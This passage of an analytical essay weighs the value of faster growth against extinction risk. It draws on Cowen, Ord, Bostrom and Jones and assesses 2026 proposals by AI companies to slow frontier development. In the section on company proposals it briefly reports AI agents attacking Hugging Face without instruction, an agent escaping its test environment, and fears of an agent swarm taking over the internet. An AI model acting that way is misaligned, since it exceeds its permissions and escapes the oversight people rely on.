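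The same applies to the extra billion dollars. On the accelerating curve described earlier, where the growth rate rises in proportion to output, the time left before the explosion is inversely proportional to output. With 25 years left, a 1 per cent larger economy would bring the explosion forward by three months. A billion dollars is about a hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would bring the explosion forward by about two hours.

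Fast growth also weakens Cowen's case over his own time horizon. Suppose that civilization lasts exactly 650 years and that its energy use doubles every year until it equals the Sun's output. It reaches that limit after 44 years and stays there for the other 606. In this case, an extra percentage point of growth adds less than eight months at the limit, or about 0.1 per cent of all the value the civilization produces. Without such fast growth, the same extra point would have multiplied the total by roughly 400. If AI makes growth fast enough, Cowen can therefore be wrong about the importance of growth even if he is right about when civilization will end.

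### Ord's missing track

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asks how much it is worth to make progress happen a year early. He imagines a short burst of progress that puts everything, including science, the economy, culture and morals, a year ahead of where it would have been. Since life has generally been getting better, this seems to make every later year better than it would have been. But humanity will end at some point, and the value of being a year ahead depends on whether that end comes earlier too.

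Suppose the world now produces 1 unit of value a year and will eventually plateau at 100 units a year. If the end comes on a fixed date, being a year ahead replaces a year like the present one with an extra year at the plateau, a gain of 100 − 1 = 99 units. If the end also comes a year sooner, people miss a year like the present one and gain none at the plateau, so they lose 1 unit. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

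| Effect on the end date of being a year ahead | Change in total value (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| None | +99 |
| Six months earlier | +49 |
| One year earlier | −1 |
| Two years earlier | −101 |

Ord doesn't try to decide which case is more likely. The Sun burning out or an asteroid strike would come at the same time however advanced people were, while nuclear war, decadence or running out of resources could come sooner if progress were faster. Starting earlier also gives a civilization that lives on sunlight more energy in total, because any light it has not yet learned to catch is lost. With a fixed stock of fuel, starting earlier mostly means running out earlier.

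Ord concludes that the value of progress is extremely sensitive to how humanity ends. The example supports this, but in it the possible gain from hurrying is 99 times the possible loss. If the end were either fixed or moved forward by exactly one year, hurrying would therefore be a good bet as long as the chance of a fixed end was more than 1 per cent. The serious danger is that a year of faster progress might bring the end forward by more than a year, either because dangerous technologies sped up more than the means of controlling them or because the rush itself made a catastrophe more likely. Ord suggests that people could instead speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. Christiano similarly expected that work on understanding where AI is heading would do more good than making it arrive sooner.

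In a comment on his essay, Ord distinguished his argument from Christiano's. He wrote that a plateau makes existential risk even more important than progress but does not make progress worthless or harmful. In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, he treats the value of the future as the area under a curve. Reaching the plateau a year early adds a strip one year wide and as tall as the plateau, while preventing an early end saves the plateau's full width.

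If value rose in proportion to energy use, that strip, one extra year of using the Sun's whole output, would be worth 19 trillion years like the present one, but only a billionth of a plateau that lasted a billion years. Ord adds that humanity might never reach a plateau, mainly because it might not survive that long.

### What remains of the case for growth

People alive today have the most to gain from growth in the next few decades, and a distant physical limit makes no difference to them. An extra percentage point of annual growth for 30 years would make the economy about a third larger. Christiano accepts this and says that faster AI progress would greatly benefit the present generation. He is uncomfortable with making people today poorer for the sake of a theory about the far future.

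In the Cato Unbound debate, the sociologist Joshua Kim asked why making Americans' grandchildren even richer should come before sharing more today, since even slow growth will probably make Americans much richer than they are now. If money matters less to people the more they have, growth does the most good where people are still poor. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive still has reason to worry about extinction, because it would kill those people too.

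**Institutions and values** might improve with growth. Cowen told Wiblin that if the world economy grew by 4.8 per cent in a year, perhaps one percentage point came from new technology and most of the rest from better management and institutions, as in China and India. He takes this as evidence that institutions are improving faster than technology. But a country can run its factories much better without getting any better at controlling weapons. The Soviet Union grew very fast under Stalin, and Cowen counts that growth as a clear benefit because it helped defeat the Nazis. Wiblin pointed out that it also led to a nuclear standoff that nobody at the time could be sure of surviving.

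Christiano separates the effects of being rich from the effects of getting rich quickly. If wealth makes people wiser or kinder, slower growth only delays that improvement. The case for speed needs evidence that fast growth itself improves a society. Such evidence probably exists for ordinary growth rates, since people may accept setbacks more readily when they expect life to get better, but we can infer little from it about an economy that doubles every year. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) expects that people will have to rebuild nearly all their institutions around AI, and notes that the United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity. At one doubling a year, growth would reach the limit set by the Sun's output in little more than 40 years.

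**The explosion may never come.** Cowen accepts that AI will be very powerful but thinks people will be slow to adapt to it. He expects adaptation to take less than 40 years but much longer than the year or two some people at Anthropic have in mind. Slow adaptation would delay an explosion without ruling it out. If growth stays near 2 per cent permanently, each extra percentage point saves far more time, as the first row of the table shows. With even odds of an explosion, a permanent extra point would save about 255 years on average, nearly all of it from the case where no explosion happens (arithmetic).

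This is a good reason to keep caring about ordinary growth, and it restores most of Cowen's case for someone who shares his time horizon. It does little to weaken Christiano's argument, because even 510 years is only a ten-millionth of the time the Sun has left.

Discounting changes the comparison more than anything else. Suppose people value each year 1 per cent less than the year before. A plateau that lasts for ever is then worth only as much as its first 100 years would be without discounting, and reaching it a year sooner adds 1 per cent to its value instead of a billionth or less. A plateau 1,530 years away is worth about one four-millionth of what it would be worth if it began today, while one 44 years away keeps nearly two-thirds of its value (arithmetic). A growth explosion would therefore give even fairly impatient people a large stake in what happens at the plateau.

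Cowen can't use this defence, since he rejects discounting well-being. Ord dislikes it too, because it might justify growth that leaves people worse off overall, provided the losses come late. A better reason to discount is that the future may not happen. A constant yearly risk of collapse has the same effect on the calculation as a discount rate, and Cowen's 650 years corresponds to a risk of about 0.15 per cent a year. Unlike impatience, that risk is something people can try to reduce.

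*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the choice, assuming that AI speeds up growth but may also cause extinction. Impatience reduces the weight of both future extinction and future riches. The result depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (η in Binder's savings formula). A planner accepts very little extinction risk when θ is above 1, however fast the growth, but a good deal more when θ is 1 or less.

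This is because when θ is above 1, each doubling of consumption is worth less to a person than the one before, and the total value has a limit. If θ is 2, endless growth is worth only twice as much as the first doubling. If θ is 1.5, Binder's value, it is worth about 3.4 times as much (arithmetic).

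## The cost and benefit of slowing AI by a year or two

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* decides how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began arguing publicly about much the same decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most capable models. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer.

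### What the companies proposed

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei still considered a slowdown impossible in January 2026, because autocracies would keep developing AI if democracies held back. By September two things had changed his mind, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to control it. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

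His plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so they could check its safety claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

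Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had agreed, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump dismissed the concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". An analyst quoted by TheWrap noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares and that investors would be paying partly for its reputation for safety. The sale in November raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

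On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals include letting regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

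Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

OpenAI published a proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable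 models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment.

These steps are small compared with a slowdown of a year or two. Six weeks is 6 per cent of two years. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next model by a full 14 days, it would take 26 models to add up to a one-year delay, compared with four to six models if each wait were 60 to 90 days (arithmetic). The real delay per model would be shorter, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

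A delay of a year or two is less drastic than it sounds if AI is already speeding up research. The Straits Times reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI doubles the pace, progress that would take four years without it takes two. Returning to the old pace would add two years without making research slower than it was when people worked without AI.

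### Two years out of a billion

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. It contains about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. With ten billion biological humans per star instead, the loss would still be about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

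Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though it looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could change the date of settlement by a few years or decades. Extinction would lose all of those future lives, so he calculated that cutting its risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

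Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. The edge of the reachable universe, 17 billion light years away in present distances, moves inwards by one light year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so the yearly loss is

3 / 17 billion ≈ 1 / 5.7 billion,

which is close to Ord's figure. Two years would cost 0.00000004 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

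Suppose that a two-year delay loses a share L of the value of the future and that the risk of extinction is p. The delay pays for itself if it cuts the risk by more than about

(1 − p) × L.

The table uses a risk of 10 per cent (arithmetic). The first row includes the lost galaxies, which make no difference to the others.

| How long civilization lasts at its plateau | Value lost to a two-year delay | Smallest cut in risk that repays it |
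|---|---|---|
| A billion years | 0.00000024 per cent | 1 in 460 million |
| A million years | 0.0002 per cent | 1 in 560,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.02 per cent | 1 in 5,600 |
| 650 years, Cowen's guess | 0.3 per cent | 1 in 360 |
| For ever, but each year counts 1 per cent less than the last | 2 per cent | 1 in 55 |

Every row except the last assumes that civilization ends on a fixed date. If delaying AI also delayed that end, the loss would be even smaller, as Ord's model of advancement implies.

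For anyone who gives future lives close to full weight, a two-year delay loses almost nothing. Even on Cowen's horizon, lowering the risk from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent would be enough to justify it. But the table leaves out any danger people face during the delay.

### People who are alive now

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a slowdown would mean similar losses for many other families. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

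In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case old age. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live about 1,400 years on average, because they could still die from accidents and other rare causes. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth about as much as a certain 40, so on this simplest calculation people should accept any risk of catastrophe below 97 per cent.

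That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A two-year delay is much easier to justify, since most people would live through it and only about 1.5 per cent would die before the new medicine arrived. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the delay helps existing people on average only if it cuts the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points (arithmetic). That is about six million times the cut in the first row of the table, but it is possible. Halving the risk, a cut of 5 percentage points, would easily justify the delay.

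A delay leaves existing people worse off when the risk is small or the delay is long. If the risk is only 1 per cent, they lose from a two-year delay even if it removes the danger completely. With a 20-year delay, about 14 per cent of them would lose their chance of a long life, so they would do better to accept a 10 per cent risk immediately.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on age. An 80-year-old American has roughly an 11 per cent chance of dying within two years, so accepting a 10 per cent risk from AI now is slightly better for them than waiting two years for perfect safety. A ten-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the people who are worst off favours moving sooner.

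The decision also depends on how fast safety improves. If m is the yearly death rate and p the risk of catastrophe, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling by more than

m × (1 − p)

a year. At a 10 per cent risk this comes to about 0.7 percentage points. If safety work reduced the risk at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year, existing people should wait nearly five years, until it had fallen to 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, they should not wait at all (arithmetic). Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly to the point where the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

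The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing as soon as it arrived. Suppose instead that lifespans stay about the same, and that AI prevents a tenth of the world's illness and early death in its first two years. According to the Global Burden of Disease Study, the world lost about 2.9 billion years of healthy life to illness and early death in 2021. A two-year delay would then mean losing 580 million healthy years, compared with the roughly 330 billion years that everyone alive has left. Cutting the risk by 0.16 percentage points would offset that loss (arithmetic). The loss to people alive today is therefore large, but whether it outweighs the gain in safety depends heavily on how much medicine would improve in those two years.

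### Risk per year and risk per technology

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons aimed at each other brings another chance of war. A step risk comes from making a particular change, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI, and people face it whether the change comes this year or in ten years.

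If faster progress leads to a safer world, it shortens the time spent exposed to state risks. But it does not remove any of the steps needed to get there, and it leaves less time to prepare for each one. Governments needed 23 years after Hiroshima to produce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If everything except diplomacy had moved ten times as fast, they would have had a little over two years to do it.

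To see how these effects combine, imagine that humanity must develop ten dangerous technologies before it reaches safety. At the normal pace this takes a century. Each technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and other causes add 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving is

0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.818,

so the total risk is 18.2 per cent. The table shows what happens if AI compresses the century into a decade (arithmetic).

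| Time taken | Risk from each technology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| 10 years | 1 per cent | 10.5 per cent |
| 10 years | 1.9 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| 10 years | 3 per cent | 27.0 per cent |

Compression helps unless having a tenth of the time to prepare nearly doubles the danger of each technology. Nobody has good data on how much the danger would rise. It might hardly change for technologies that designers can test thoroughly within months, but it could rise many times over where safety depends on treaties, new laws or slow experiments.

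A more realistic estimate of the harm from a two-year slowdown includes the other existential risks people would face during the delay. Ord's estimates of these risks in *The Precipice* (2020) add up to about 9 per cent over a century, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If they continue at that rate during the delay, and AI would have ended them, the delay has to lower a 10 per cent risk from AI by about 0.18 percentage points to break even. That reduction is modest, though it is about 800,000 times the one needed to offset the lost starlight and galaxies. Some of the risks in Ord's total come from engineered diseases, which slower AI might also make less likely.

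### Models in which speed makes the future safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, spending half as long at each level halves the risk from that level. Faster growth also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

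In their model the yearly risk is

δ = d × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of output that people consume, and d is a constant. The rest of output goes into safety. The exponent α says how quickly technology makes the world more dangerous, and β how strongly risk falls when people consume less and spend more on safety. An ideal planner chooses x so that the enjoyment from consuming slightly more just equals the harm from the added risk. Once people are rich, the best policy makes the yearly risk proportional to

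A^(−(θ − 1)(β − α) / (β + θ − 1)),

where θ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is above 1 and β is greater than α, the exponent is negative, so risk eventually falls as technology improves. Early on it may rise, because poor people want consumption more than safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after an economist who suggested that inequality follows a similar path. Faster growth brings the safe part of the curve closer.

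Safety spending has to grow enormously for this to work. With α = 1, β = 2 and θ = 2, a tenfold improvement in technology cuts the yearly risk by just over half, but the share of output that people consume falls by nearly four-fifths. Consumption only about doubles, and almost all of the extra output goes into safety (arithmetic). If the share spent on safety stayed fixed, the yearly risk would rise in proportion to A^α, and a higher level of technology would make the world permanently more dangerous.

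Real AI companies do not behave like that planner. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who don't own their shares, so they have too little reason to pay for preventing it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Amodei's essay, said that the companies were "underinvesting in safety", Singh reports. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that sufficiently bad policy can reverse their result. So can risks that come from speed itself. If moving k times as fast multiplies the yearly risk by kᶻ, the total risk at each level of technology changes by a factor of

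k^(z − 1).

Faster progress lowers the total risk if z is below 1 and raises it if z is above 1. If z equals 1, each step carries a fixed risk, so the pace makes no difference.

Chad Jones sets up a starker choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A society can use AI for as long as it likes. While it does, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of extinction. If it stops, it keeps what it has gained and faces no further risk. It should stop once another year's growth is worth less than another year's danger, which happens when

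v = g / δ = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

| θ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4 per cent |

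As in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the answer depends heavily on θ. Jones also finds that even the cautious society will accept much larger risks if AI helps people live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Bostrom's patients agree to the surgery for the same reason.

In Jones's model, people can't spend money to reduce the risk from AI, and the risk starts only when they start using it. A two-year delay would therefore achieve nothing unless it made AI less dangerous. If the delay halved the yearly risk, then with θ at 2 the society would use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and its total risk would rise slightly, from 4.4 to 5.3 per cent (arithmetic). It would be better off overall because its consumption would reach three times today's level, but most of the benefit of the safer technology would come as growth rather than lower risk.

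Jones concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk is easy to justify, even for people who care nothing about future generations. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. The result depends on the spending reducing the risk, and the case for slowing AI likewise depends on the extra time reducing it.

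### Whether a slowdown would work

Amodei himself raises the objection that rivals would carry on. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that he wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and to protect that lead by denying China advanced chips. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he puts the lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A slowdown of one or two years would use up that lead, so he would need either an agreement with China, which he doubts is achievable, or chip controls tight enough to slow China by about as much.

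Competition between companies in the same country also makes it harder to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Binder's argument about competition between countries also applies to these companies, since one that holds back may lose the power to influence what happens next.

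But a slowdown can be worthwhile even if not everyone joins. Suppose a careful company could cut its risk of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent by waiting, while a careless rival that overtook it would create a risk of 15 per cent. Waiting would lower the expected risk as long as the chance of being overtaken was below a half. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei claims, and asks him whether he would support a pause that every country joined. That is a fair question, because Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause have nothing to do with China.

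Another objection is that chips would pile up during a slowdown, so AI would leap forward when the slowdown ended. If nobody trained a new frontier model for two years, but each year the stock of AI chips doubled and software became three times as efficient, the next model could use 36 times as much effective compute. That is about half the usual step from one numbered GPT model to the next (arithmetic). A sudden jump of that size would make testing harder, but AI would still be less capable than after two years of uninterrupted development, in which new models would have helped with research. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. Amodei's waiting periods largely avoid the problem, because training continues between them.

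The extra time could also be wasted. Amodei thinks this would have happened if AI development had paused in 2023, when a widely signed open letter called for it. He writes that studying the dangers of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are capable enough to learn from. This agrees with Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the end, but it also means the best time to pause may always seem slightly later.

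Anthropic says it has used its six weeks to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems and has moved over 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security. Fixing security holes makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't show that a more capable model would be safe. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have begun, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month when it filed for its share sale in October.

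Embedded evaluators could answer that criticism, since they could see the schedules and publish their findings. thezvi reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Self-regulation has a mixed record. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep genetic engineering from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, a kind of pressure AI companies also face.

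Finally, slowing AI could concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the rules to protect rich companies from competition, because only they could afford to comply. Amodei's proposal limits the danger somewhat by leaving American states free to pass stricter laws and AI companies liable for harm they negligently cause, but it would still give a regulator the power to decide which models exist.

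Fast progress also concentrates power. A six-month lead makes one country's economy about 1.4 times as large as another's if both double every year, but 64 times as large if both double every month. A slower pace would give the country behind more time to catch up before the gap became too wide to close.
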